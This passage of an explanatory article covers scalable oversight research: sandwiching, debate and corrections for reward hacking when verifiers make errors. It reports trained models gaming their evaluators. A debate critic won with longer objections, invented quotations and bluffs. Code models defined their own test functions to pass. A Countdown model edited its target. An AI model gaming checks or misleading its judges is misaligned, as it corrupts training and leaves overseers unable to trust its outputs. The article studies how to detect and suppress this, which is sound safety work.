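By the formula above, debate recovered about 45% of the gap. The absolute gain is only two points, based on three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with reference answers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty. They consider it more important that accuracy didn't collapse. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that stays accurate even if they train too long.

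Kenton and colleagues also relied heavily on the answer key, which let them find the best point in each run and score thousands of answers at no extra cost. With $200 checks, the company would need to spend nearly $1.4 million per method, for about 6,800 checked answers, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between 72.6% and 74.7% at the usual 5% significance level. A fall from 73% to 63% during training would be far easier to detect, requiring about 340 checks before and 340 after. Sparse expert checks could therefore probably warn a company that its model had begun to exploit its raters badly, but they would be a poor way to choose between two methods of similar quality.

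### How the critic also learned to win approval

The critic's reward was the judge's disapproval, which is as much a proxy as the judge's approval. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every debate, because the judge tended to believe longer objections. Kenton and colleagues then limited objections to 50, 100 or 150 words. They think that players trained with debate will probably learn to exploit the judge by default unless designers restrict them in some way, but they concede that a tight word limit also stops a critic from explaining a subtle error.

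Even with the limit, some critics quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by not letting it reason at length, the critic invented quotations and bluffed. With the weaker judge, letting the solver reply to the critic brought accuracy close to what the stronger judge had achieved without replies.

In one side experiment, Kenton and colleagues did use ground truth in training. They froze the solver and trained only the critic, using the reference answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it learned slowly when its task was to persuade the fixed judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge was too noisy or changed its verdict too rarely. This suggests that a company with some checked answers may do better to use them to train a better judge than a better advocate. However, the critic had a label for every solution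 it saw, so the experiment doesn't show how few labels would be enough.

Kenton and colleagues also found that when they cut the training set to a fifth of its size, learning to persuade the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. They suspect that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, while mathematical skill depends more on the problem. If they are right, a few exploitable prompts could teach a policy a trick that it then uses everywhere.

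The closest parallel from the same year had worse results. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues used a similar set-up to train a smaller open model on easier mathematics problems. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the easier problems, which left the policy and the judge with little to learn. Two experiments with different outcomes are limited evidence, and both used mathematics problems.

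Researchers use sandwiching to test debate and other methods from *scalable oversight*, the study of how to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth's main worry about Cotra's wider programme was that training on human feedback produces things that look good to humans. He called projects doomed if they also judge their success by human feedback, arguing that researchers will produce impressive demonstrations and miss the problem, since the investors and engineers watching are human too.

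The objection also applies to experts, since they are human too. A senior engineer may approve a recovery procedure that is clearly written and works on a spare server but loses data under heavy load. Wentworth nevertheless regarded sandwiching as the most promising part of Cotra's proposal, provided that the experts stayed out of training. A policy trained only on the raters' approval has had no chance to adapt to the engineers, so it will mislead them mainly where they share a weakness with the raters. In those cases, the experiment will appear to succeed when it has not.

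Wentworth still gave 80% odds that any solution to the sandwiching problem that works across domains would require major conceptual progress. He based this on ordinary experience. If a business owner who knows nothing about contracts hires a good lawyer, he expected the contract to be worse than one written by someone who understands both the business and the law. People have had this problem for centuries and, in his view, have no good solution.

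Cotra replied that attempts at sandwiching might produce the conceptual progress he was asking for. She also doubted that the flashiest demonstrations would ignore the problem, because getting past the limits of human feedback would impress machine-learning researchers more than simply collecting it. She thought researchers had put in too little effort to know whether the problem was fairly easy or very hard.

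They disagreed partly about whether hard judgements can be broken into easy ones. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, suggested that the business owner might do as well as an expert after a year of studying the relevant law, and that a large team of AI copies might replace that year of study. Cotra gave the example of choosing where to live. She could send one copy of herself to assess each feature of each neighbourhood and have others combine the reports. Wentworth pointed out that this assumes the problem can be divided up, and Cotra agreed that her hope depends on dividing the question "how good is this proposed action?" into manageable parts.

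The later experiments partly support each of them. When raters had no help, Wen and colleagues found the problem Wentworth feared. Kenton and colleagues found that the right help can delay it. However, earlier versions had failed, and the researchers had an answer key to confirm which version worked.

### The doubts of Yudkowsky and Hubinger

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal. He was more sympathetic than she had expected, but he thought the deeper problem was that nobody knew what GPT-3 was thinking. He preferred research that located the medical knowledge inside the model and made the model use it to research that applied better pressure from outside. He considered helping non-experts match experts a different project. Cotra answered that there was room for both, and that sandwiching had a concrete problem statement, which made progress easy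 to recognize.

Yudkowsky did think researchers could use the two groups, by trying to build a system that doesn't fool people who are easy to fool, then testing it on people who are harder to fool. His conditions were that the system must not anticipate the second group's inspection, that it must not be too capable, and that the researchers must not try too many times. The last condition addresses the problem of the 20 methods, since each rejection by the checkers helps select a system that gets past them.

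Hubinger had a more practical worry, that researchers trying to make a model give good medical advice would spend most of their time on engineering specific to medicine. He preferred that they work directly on getting models to tell the truth. Cotra replied that she wanted a useful result only as a sign that the researchers had picked a hard enough problem, and that they should skip the work of turning it into a product. She also thought that a project about honesty would drift towards correcting lies that people can already spot, when the interesting cases are those where the model knows more than its supervisors. Hubinger said this made him more convinced, but he still expected a lot of wasted engineering.

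### Reasoning from domains with a checker to domains without one

A sandwiching experiment needs supervisors who can't recognize a correct output and someone who can, to compute the score. The two groups can differ in expertise or time, as in the experiments above, or in information. For example, researchers might let the model read a whole scientific paper but show the supervisors only the abstract, then compare the supervisors' verdicts with those of people who have read the whole paper.

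Some questions don't fit this pattern even when experts are plentiful. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, pointed out that people can disagree about a moral question without any of them being mistaken, which leaves it unclear whose verdict the non-experts should try to reproduce. Wentworth thought this mattered less than it seemed, because most of what people value is so obvious that nobody argues about it. Since a server either starts or doesn't, the difficulty hardly arises for the company's technical answers.

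Cotra argued from continuity that the results could be relied on elsewhere. She saw no particular reason why a method that worked in several domains and for people at several levels of ability, without ever drawing on the experts' knowledge, would stop working when the model went from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. Yudkowsky thought this reasoning needed much more care. A method might work only because the model was still too weak to understand human psychology in detail, because training applied little optimization pressure, or because the test questions resembled those in training. He wanted researchers to list such conditions explicitly whenever they claimed success.

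Kenton and colleagues also note that their judge and policy had similar designs and training, whereas a human supervising a far more capable AI would have little in common with it. They add that mathematical answers are definite, and that a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one when no definite answer exists.

It is easier to generalize from a method's failure in sandwiching than from its success. If a method lets a policy mislead its supervisors on problems where an expert can see the deception, there is little reason to trust the method on problems where nobody can. A success shows only that the method withstood the pressure and the gap in ability that the researchers tried. Sandwiching is therefore a good way to discard methods before anyone depends on them, and a few expert checks are enough for this if the failures are large.

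For models that surpass every expert, Cotra suggested giving both non-experts and experts the best available tools. With a good method, ordinary people and professional stock analysts, for example, should then train models that behave alike. If the models behaved differently, that would show something had gone wrong, even if no one more capable could judge them. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because the tools could mislead both groups in the same way.

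## Random checks of accepted answers in a 2026 study

In sandwiching, the experts' verdicts stay out of training to keep them independent as evidence. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) instead uses checks on a random sample of accepted answers to change the training update. It proves that no method can guarantee a fix for the verifier's errors from the verifier's verdicts alone, and tests a correction on a small language model.

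In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic test called the *verifier* supplies the reward, for example by comparing an answer with a reference solution or running code against a set of tests. The analysis needs only a fixed rule that accepts or rejects each answer, so it also applies to the company's raters as long as they are consistent.

### Acceptance and the share of errors

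Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, averaged over prompts, and let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so a fraction p(1 − q) of all answers is correct. A fraction pq is accepted but wrong, and they call these answers hacks. The remaining answers are wrong and rejected. In the company's example, p is 0.9 and q is 0.02, so 88.2% of answers are correct and 1.8% are hacks.

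The average reward is simply p, whatever the value of q. Training can therefore raise the reward and lower correctness at the same time. Suppose p rises from 0.70 to 0.80 while q rises from 0.30 to 0.45. The share of correct answers then falls from 49% to 44%. In general, correctness falls whenever

p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt

The left side is the correctness lost as errors make up a larger share of accepted answers, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers.

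To find out when q grows, Moya and colleagues replace the small noisy steps of real training with *gradient flow*, in which the parameters move continuously in the exact direction that increases p fastest. Under this idealization, p never falls, but q can rise or fall.

### Two pressures that make errors spread

For each group of answers, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability. It is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that group more common. Write s_G for correct answers, s_H for accepted errors and s_N for rejected answers. The log odds that an accepted answer is wrong, log(q/(1 − q)), then change at the rate

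p(1 − p) · [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² ]

and q grows exactly when the bracket is positive.

The second term is *hack bias*. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share, so training reinforces them more as they become more common. This term is never negative, and it tends to compound because a larger q makes it stronger.

The first term is *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. Suppose the company's raters mostly reject vague answers, so training makes the answers more specific. If answers with invented configuration options are even more specific than correct ones, training favours them most. But if the raters reject most inventions, training the model away from rejected answers also moves it away from the inventions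 they accepted. Leakage is then negative and works against the bias.

The simplest case has one question with one possible answer in each group, and each answer has its own parameter. The bracket then equals 2q − 1, so errors spread only if they already make up more than half of the accepted answers. With the company's 2%, the bias is weak, and the outcome depends mainly on leakage.

Moya and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where a policy chose among 48 fixed responses to each of eight prompts. Leakage started at −1 and the bias at 4q, so errors should spread at first if q is above 25%. When q started at 10%, acceptance and correctness rose together. When it started at 30%, correctness rose and later fell, and at 50% correctness fell throughout. They then kept q at 30% and changed only the rejected responses. With leakage of +1, correctness began to fall early, and with leakage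 of −3, it did not fall in the range they plotted.

A low error rate is therefore not enough to protect a model from this. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the outcome depends more on whether the policy can learn to trigger a verifier's errors than on how often they occur. In one experiment they reviewed, randomly flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test by less than four points. In another, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% because the checker had a false positive tied to the word "python". Moya and colleagues analyze the second kind of error, since their verifier always gives the same verdict on a given answer.

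### Why the training record cannot reveal the errors

Moya and colleagues prove three limits on what anyone can do with a very complete training record, which a company might study in the hope of finding accepted errors. The record contains every prompt, answer and verdict, as well as the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients. It leaves out only direct information about correctness.

Proposition 4.1 in the study shows that a monitor that reads only the training record has a detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate. The proposition compares two worlds with the same starting model and verifier. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. If both training runs use the same random choices, they draw the same first prompt, sample the same answer, get the same verdict and make the same update. The second step is then identical too, and so is every later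 one. The record therefore has the same probability distribution in both worlds, and the monitor raises an alarm equally often in each.

Proposition 4.2 shows that knowing that errors exist doesn't reveal which answers are wrong. For any labelling of the accepted answers as correct or wrong, swapping the labels leaves the record unchanged. A monitor therefore makes the same prediction about any given answer under both labellings, and that prediction is right under only one of them. Its error probabilities under the two labellings add up to 1, so under at least one it does no better than a coin toss.

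Moya and colleagues use *selective control* to mean making accepted errors rarer without making correct answers rarer. By Proposition 4.3, no controller that adjusts the updates using only the record can guarantee this, even if it doesn't have to identify the errors. If it suppresses errors under one labelling, it suppresses correct answers under the swapped labelling.

The common penalty on drift from the starting model limits how much the probability of accepted errors can change, but it doesn't determine whether that probability rises or falls. If K is the average KL divergence from the starting model, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, the probability can change by at most √(K/2). When K is 0.02, that is 10 percentage points.

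These results limit what can be guaranteed, but a method can still work on a particular task. For the company, the swapped labelling would make 8,820 of the 9,000 approved answers wrong and the 180 errors correct. Any engineer would reject that labelling, but only by using knowledge of databases and servers that the verdicts don't contain. Moya and colleagues agree that such knowledge can rule out the labellings their proofs need. The debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues, which improved accuracy without using reference answers for the reward, is also consistent with the proofs. Debate relies on the assumption that a critic can argue more convincingly against wrong answers than against right ones, and a swapped labelling would usually violate it. The propositions are most useful for testing proposed safeguards, each of which has to add some information or assumption about correctness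 to the verdicts.

### An earlier argument about corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues used a similar swap in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Their agent moves between states and observes a reward that may differ from the true one. For example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

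Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1. If we replace each true reward r with 1 − r and change the corruption to match, the agent observes the same numbers. The robot, for example, can't tell whether the reward for showering is false and the reward for baking cakes is real, or the other way round. If the agent earns a true total of G over t steps under the original rewards, it earns t − G under the reversed ones. So when any corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst policy.

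Assuming that reward corruption is rare doesn't solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues constructed cases with at most two corrupt states in which an agent did almost as badly as possible, even though it treated the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward.

Everitt and colleagues found a solution for cases where the agent can get information about a state from elsewhere. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other evidence to correct an inflated reward. The agent can learn the true reward in finite time if it can get information about each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2k states when at most k are corrupt. In the second case, most of the reports must be right. The researchers concluded that semi-supervised reinforcement learning could meet the first condition,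 since a supervisor could evaluate a robot's behaviour once it was back in the lab.

This gave Christiano's proposal some formal support, but the argument applies most naturally to faulty sensors. Everitt and colleagues thought a supervisor's own mistakes probably required different assumptions.

They also showed that an agent can limit the damage without better information by choosing at random among all the states with high observed rewards, instead of going to the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high true rewards are common, the agent loses at most about 6% of the maximum reward under their simplest assumptions. This is less promising for the company, because convincing wrong answers to a question may well outnumber the right ones.

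### Correcting the update with random checks

A check supplies the missing information by ruling out every labelling that disagrees with its result. In each round of Moya and colleagues' method, the policy answers some prompts and the verifier accepts or rejects each answer. The method then checks each accepted answer independently with probability ρ.

The next step is to estimate h, the gradient of the probability of accepted errors. With n answers in the round, the estimate is

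h ≈ (1/n) · Σ (e/ρ) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where e is 1 if a check has found the answer to be wrong, and 0 otherwise. As in the baseline for Christiano's proposal, the weight 1/ρ makes up for the unchecked answers, so the estimate is right on average at any positive check rate.

Subtracting h from the ordinary update fixes the weak incentive that resulted when the company overrode its raters at a check rate of 1%. The subtraction has the same effect as giving each error found a reward of 1 − 100 = −99. The average reward for an accepted error is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−99) = 0, so the incentive to be correct is 1 instead of 0.01.

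Subtracting h may also suppress correct answers, because all answers share the same parameters. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of h that lies along g, the gradient of acceptance:

v = h − [(g · h) / ‖g‖²] · g

They subtract v instead of h. Because v is at right angles to g, a small step along v leaves acceptance unchanged to first order, so any remaining effect is much smaller than the step. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so any probability that the accepted errors lose goes to the correct answers.

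For example, suppose a model has two parameters, with g = (3, 0) and h = (1, 1). The gradient for correct answers is g − h = (2, −1). For a small step, subtracting h lowers the probability of accepted errors by 2 units and that of correct answers by 1. The projection gives v = (0, 1). Subtracting v lowers the probability of accepted errors by 1 unit and raises that of correct answers by 1.

The correction also has to outweigh the pressure from the ordinary reward. If the checks cover all accepted errors and the correction remains effective throughout training, Moya and colleagues prove that

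q(t) ≤ q(0) · e^(−λκt) + [D / (4λκ)] · (1 − e^(−λκt))

Here λ is the strength of the correction, κ is a lower limit on its effectiveness, and D is an upper limit on the pressure that makes q grow. The first term fades with time, and the second approaches D/(4λκ). If D is 0.4 and λκ is 2, the bound on the error share settles at 5%. A stronger correction lowers this bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that errors will disappear while the pressure lasts.

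### The digit-replacement experiment

Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, an open language model with about 0.5 billion parameters. Each prompt gave six digits and a rule for replacing each one with a pair of digits. The full answer had twelve digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt also contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so the model could get approval by copying it.

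The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers with a wrong last digit. They then used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces each one according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average. Each run had 20 rounds of 16 answers, or 320 in total.

The table gives results on new prompts, averaged over five runs.

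| Training | Accepted answers checked | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | none | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO alone | none | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | 100% | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | 50% | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| GRPO with projected correction | 25% | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| GRPO with correction, no projection | 100% | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| GRPO with correction, no projection | 25% | 99.5% | 96.1% |

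All of these training runs would have looked successful from the acceptance rate alone. Checking a quarter of the accepted answers took an average of 72.0 checks per run, compared with 292.6 for checking them all. Correctness was about two points lower, a difference no larger than the typical variation between runs. Checking half of the answers gave a worse result than checking a quarter, so the experiment can't show how correctness depends on the check rate within this range.

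The projection did not improve the final results, but it helped earlier, when the researchers checked every accepted answer. After five rounds, correctness on a small set of separate prompts was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it. The two versions used different numbers of checks, which might explain part of the difference.

The conditions favoured sparse checks because 56% of the accepted answers were already wrong before GRPO began. A second starting mixture, with 61% wrong, gave similar results when the researchers checked every accepted answer. At an error share of 56%, 72 checks would find about 40 errors, although the actual number was probably lower because errors became rarer during training. At the company's error share of 2%, 72 checks would find 1.4 errors on average.

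Most of the errors also probably had the same cause, copying the hint, so each error a check found gave information about the rest. The company's 180 accepted errors, by contrast, may have little in common.

### How many checks the correction needs

The noise is easiest to calculate for a simpler quantity, the error share q itself. Take only accepted answers, and let each one contribute 1/ρ if a check finds it wrong and 0 otherwise. The average contribution is q, and the variance per answer is

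q/ρ − q²

With n answers, the standard error is the square root of this variance divided by n. Suppose the company wants a standard error of 0.01 when the true value of q is 0.02.

| Check rate | Accepted answers needed | Checks | Errors found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 196 | 196 | 3.9 |
| 10% | 1,996 | 200 | 4.0 |
| 1% | 19,996 | 200 | 4.0 |

The company needs about 200 checks, costing $40,000, at every checking rate, because precision depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the share of answers checked. Generating 20,000 answers at two cents each adds only about $400. The estimate is still crude, since its standard error of one percentage point is half the true value. Halving that error would take about 800 checks.

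The precision of h also depends mainly on how many errors the checks find. But the policy changes during training, so the company can't collect checks for months and then make one good update. Suppose each update uses 1,000 accepted answers, about 20 of which are wrong, and the check rate is 1%. About ten answers get checked, and there is an 82% chance that the checks find no errors, in which case there is no correction. If a check does find an error, it counts as 100 errors, about five times the actual number. The corrections are right on average, but nearly every update corrects too little or too much.

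In the digit experiment, Moya and colleagues rescaled each correction to match the size of the ordinary training step, with a minimum size when that step was very small. This kept a single heavily weighted error from causing a very large update, but it couldn't reduce the noise in the correction's direction. The noise seems to matter in larger models too. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a form of 1/ρ reweighting suppressed accepted errors in a 3-billion-parameter model but left it 6.1 to 11.8 points less accurate than when it was trained with targeted checks on the same budget.

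### Which assumptions would fail in practice

The assumption most likely to fail is that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) counted mistakes on 500 mathematics problems.

According to the same paper, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of the answers and wrongly accepted none, while a language model acting as judge wrongly rejected 16.2% and wrongly accepted 33.6%. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and most often these were rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

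When a verifier rejects some correct answers, reducing accepted errors no longer guarantees that more answers are correct. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 answers that the company's raters reject are correct, which is 3% of all answers. If training eliminates those correct answers and the correction raises the share of answers that are both accepted and correct by two percentage points, overall correctness falls by one point. The method can't detect this because it checks only accepted answers. The company could use some of its checks on rejected answers, but would then have fewer for finding accepted errors. The three impossibility results still hold, since allowing wrongful rejections only adds to the possible labellings.

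The method also needs every check to be right, and even a low rate of mistaken checks matters when wrong answers are rare. If 2% of accepted answers are wrong and the checker marks 2% of the correct ones as wrong, about half of the corrections will suppress correct answers.

Coverage will fail for some answers as well. For instance, the company may be unable to test advice about a customer's live system because it has no copy of that system. Such answers have a check rate of zero, and no weight can make up for that. Moya and colleagues simulated this by letting the checks reach only a fixed part of the responses. Accepted errors remained common when that part was small but fell almost to zero as it grew. Many errors that no check could reach also disappeared, because suppressing the known errors suppressed similar ones.

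The theorem also assumes exact gradients, an unchanging verifier and a fixed mix of prompts. Exact gradients may not be critical, because the digit experiment still worked with sampled gradients and ordinary training steps. But the experiment kept the verifier fixed, while developers who retrain a reward model in rounds change which errors it accepts.

The main difficulty in extrapolating from the study is that it used a 0.5-billion-parameter model with one obvious shortcut. A more capable model might find many ways to win approval, each of them rare. If 2% of accepted answers are wrong, finding 40 errors takes about 2,000 random checks, which would cost $400,000 at the company's prices. If those errors were split evenly among ten kinds, the company would have about four examples of each.

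## Choosing which outputs to check on a fixed budget

Random checks mostly confirm right answers when errors are rare, so a company with a limited budget would rather use its checks where they change the training most. Li and colleagues studied how to do this with models that had already learned a trick for getting wrong answers accepted. They separate the choice of which accepted answers to check from the choice of what reward to give an answer that turns out to be wrong.

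Their main test bed is a set of LeetCode programming problems, in a training environment that Wong and colleagues built in 2026. If a program defines its own test function, the routine test runs that function, so a wrong program can pass. The ground-truth check runs the problem's real tests. An accepted program earns a reward of 3.5, and a rejected program that compiles earns 0.5.

The model was Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. At every training step, it wrote 16 programs for each of 16 problems. All runs lasted 40 steps and started from the same partly trained model, at a point when 24.2% of its programs were accepted errors. In the main comparison, the budget was enough to check 33% of the accepted programs.

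### The deterrence condition

A simple calculation gives a first estimate of how many checks are enough. Suppose an accepted error earns a, a check reaches it with probability ρ, and its reward then drops to c. Here ρ is a share of the accepted answers, not of all answers. On average, the error earns

a − ρ(a − c)

Let b be the reward for an ordinary rejected answer. Errors stop paying once their average reward falls below b, which happens when

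ρ > (a − b) / (a − c)

If a caught error gets the same reward as any other failure, c equals b and the threshold is 100%. The company was in this position when it overrode its raters. Li and colleagues mostly used a penalty of c = −2.5. The average reward for an error is then 3.5 − 6ρ, which stays above the 0.5 given for an honest failure until ρ reaches 0.5. With random checks on 33% of accepted programs, an error still gets about 1.52 on average, three times the reward for an honest failure.

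A heavier penalty lowers the threshold, which falls to 20% with c = −11.5. Similarly, a large fine for travelling without a ticket can make up for rare inspections. But the calculation is based on one answer's reward in isolation, whereas GRPO compares each answer's reward with those of the others in its group.

### Why an error gains most when few other answers pass

GRPO turns each reward r into an *advantage*, using the mean r̄ and standard deviation σ of the rewards in the group:

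A = (r − r̄) / (σ + ε)

The constant ε is tiny and only prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable, and a larger one does so more strongly. If the verifier accepts k of the K answers in a group and the others all earn b, each accepted answer has an advantage of about

√( (K − 1)(K − k) / (K · k) )

Suppose only one of 16 programs passes. The mean reward is 0.69 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so the accepted program has an advantage of (3.5 − 0.69)/0.75 = 3.75. If 12 programs pass, the mean is 2.75, the standard deviation is 1.34, and each accepted program has an advantage of only 0.56.

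| Accepted programs in a group of 16 | Advantage of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0 |

A wrong answer is therefore reinforced most strongly when it's the only one in its group to pass. As Gupta and Joshi note, a group in which every answer earns the same reward gives no gradient, and such groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes.

Li and colleagues sort the groups by number of accepted answers and check every accepted answer in each group, starting with the smallest number, until the budget runs out. For example, suppose four groups have 2, 4, 10 and 14 accepted answers, and the budget allows checking a third of these 30 answers, or 10. The method checks the first two groups, which takes 6 checks. It then checks the group of 10 with probability 0.4, so that the average number of checks is exactly 10.

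The penalty of −2.5 also follows from the group comparison. It equals 2b − a, which is as far below the failure reward b as an accepted error's reward a is above it. In a group with four errors and twelve failures, each error starts with an advantage of 1.68. If a check finds all four errors and their reward is lowered to 0.5, the same as a failure's, every program has the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. If their reward is lowered to −2.5, their advantage becomes −1.68, and training discourages the trick as strongly as it would have encouraged it.

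Reversing a lone error in this way takes one check and changes the error's advantage by 7.5. In a group with 12 errors and four failures, the change is about 1.1 per check. Li and colleagues prove that checking the groups with the fewest accepted answers first minimizes the total push on errors. This result covers methods that check whole groups, select them only by the number accepted, and use one fixed penalty. The proof assumes that a check's value never rises with the number accepted, which would be false if errors were concentrated in groups where nearly every answer is accepted.

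### Results when a third of accepted programs could be checked

The table gives accepted errors as a share of all programs in the last ten steps. All runs with checks used a penalty of −2.5. Each method had three runs, but training without checks had only one.

| Programs checked | Accepted errors | Checks per run |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with fewest accepted programs first | 0.00–0.16% | about 1,350 |
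| Random groups | 36–52% | about 2,600 |
| Random single programs | 46–56% | about 2,650 |
| None | 53% | 0 |

With the same penalty and budget rule, the choice of groups decided whether the trick disappeared or spread. The successful method also used about half as many checks, because the budget was a share of accepted programs and fewer programs passed once the trick was gone. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of its checks caught an error, compared with 44% to 46% of checks on random groups. Few programs pass on hard problems, and those that do are probably more likely to have used the trick.

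Targeted checks did not make the model better at programming. Correctness in the last ten steps was 34% to 42% with targeted checks and 33% to 43% with random groups. Targeting did turn accepted errors into visible failures, which would be valuable to the company because its customers act on the answers its raters accept. It also nearly eliminated the habit behind the errors, which was writing programs that defined their own test function. Fewer than 0.4% of programs did this with targeted checks, compared with 84% to 95% with random groups, including nearly all the correct ones.

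The reward for a caught error mattered just as much. When eight groups were checked per step and a caught error earned 0.5, accepted errors stayed at 46% with targeted groups and 42% with random ones. Changing the reward to −2.5 reduced the targeted figure to 0.04%. With a reward of 0.5, even checking every accepted program was not reliable, and accepted errors ended at 1.4%, 8.4% and 21.1% in three runs. Correct programs that also contained the trick still earned full reward, which helped the trick persist. Checking every accepted program with a reward of −2.5 left no accepted errors in any of the three runs.

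### Why a harsher penalty cannot replace checks

Random checks on 33% of accepted programs failed, which is consistent with the deterrence condition because 33% is below the 50% threshold. However, meeting the condition is not sufficient when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

Take the group with four errors and twelve failures again. If a check covers the group and the errors get −11.5 instead of −2.5, their advantage is still −1.68, because the heavier penalty increases the standard deviation by the same factor. If the company checks such groups at random with probability ρ, the average advantage of an error is

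(1 − ρ) · 1.68 − ρ · 1.68 = 1.68 · (1 − 2ρ)

This stays positive until ρ reaches 0.5, however severe the penalty. Without the division, the deterrence condition would be exactly right for this group.

Li and colleagues tested the case where the two calculations disagree, with a penalty of −11.5 and random checks on 40% of accepted programs. By the deterrence condition, an error then gets an average reward of −2.5, far less than an honest failure. But checking whole groups did not suppress the errors in either of two runs. Checking single programs at the same rate worked better, because one heavily penalized error also shrinks the advantage of the uncaught errors in its group. Even so, accepted errors climbed back to 13.7% by the end of one of the two runs.

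The condition isn't necessary either when checks are targeted, because it assumes that every error is equally likely to be checked. With a penalty of −0.25, it would require checks on 80% of accepted programs, but targeted checks on 33% suppressed the errors in the one run that tried this. Errors in the groups with the fewest accepted programs are almost certain to be checked, and the errors that go unchecked gain little anyway.

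A better forecast comes from adding up the average advantages of all errors before training starts. Li and colleagues did this on about 1,000 prompts for each method, and predicted that errors would persist if the total was positive and disappear if it was negative. The prediction was correct in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 where they had recorded it in advance. The size of the total was less informative. One method produced a more negative total than targeting but ended with more accepted errors, 48% compared with 31%. The forecast also requires someone to check every accepted answer on the test prompts, which the company could hardly afford.

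### How low the check rate can go

All the runs below checked the groups with the fewest accepted programs first.

| Accepted programs checked | Treatment of caught errors | Accepted errors late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | Reward of −2.5 | 0.00–0.16% |
| 20% | Reward of −2.5 | 0.12% and 0.27% |
| 10% | Reward of −2.5 | 40.2% and 45.0% |
| 10% | Reward of −11.5 | 2.0% midway, then 10.2% |
| 10% | Reward of −2.5, changes in advantage multiplied by 3.1 | 0.04% |

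With the ordinary penalty, the minimum checking rate lies between 10% and 20%. At 10%, the checked groups were too few to outweigh the reinforcement of errors in the unchecked groups. The heavier penalty only delayed the failure, and when training continued, accepted errors reached 44.9% within ten more steps. Multiplying the change in the advantages worked because it came after the division by the standard deviation, so the division couldn't cancel it. That result comes from a single run, which checked 456 of the 10,240 programs the model wrote, or 4.5%.

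Using fewer checks at the start may not reduce the total. One failed run at 10% used 801 checks, while the successful runs at 20% used roughly 800 to 870. The failed run used about as many because it kept producing accepted errors to check.

The minimum also depends on how far the trick has spread. In one run that started 40 steps later, targeted checks on 20% of accepted programs left accepted errors at 31%. In other runs where the trick spread, the share of errors in groups with at least 12 accepted programs rose from about half to over 80%. The groups with few accepted programs then had no more errors than random ones, so targeting them no longer helped.

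Checking 20% of the company's 9,000 approved answers would take 1,800 checks and cost $360,000 for every 10,000 answers. The experiments don't show whether the company would need that many. Its errors are much rarer than those in LeetCode, so they affect training less but are harder to find.

### Why a random quarter was enough for Moya and colleagues

In the digit task of Moya and colleagues, random checks on a quarter of accepted answers were enough, while random checks on a third failed in LeetCode. The main reason is that each error found in the digit task was weighted by 1/ρ, which made up for unchecked errors on average. The fixed penalty in LeetCode did not. The digit correction was also a separate term in the update, so the comparison within groups couldn't weaken it.

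A second test bed supports this explanation. Khalifa and colleagues introduced Countdown-Code in 2026. In it, a model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, but it can cheat by changing the target in its own file. Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on this task, starting when about a quarter of its answers were wrong but accepted. Random checks on 28% of accepted answers did suppress the cheating once they weighted caught errors by 1/ρ, provided that they also left out the division by the standard deviation.

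With the division, accepted errors stayed at 19%. If one error is caught in a group with four errors and four failures, its weighted reward is −5.94 and its advantage is −2.42, close to the lowest possible in a group of eight. The three uncaught errors each have an advantage of +0.59, so training still reinforces them.

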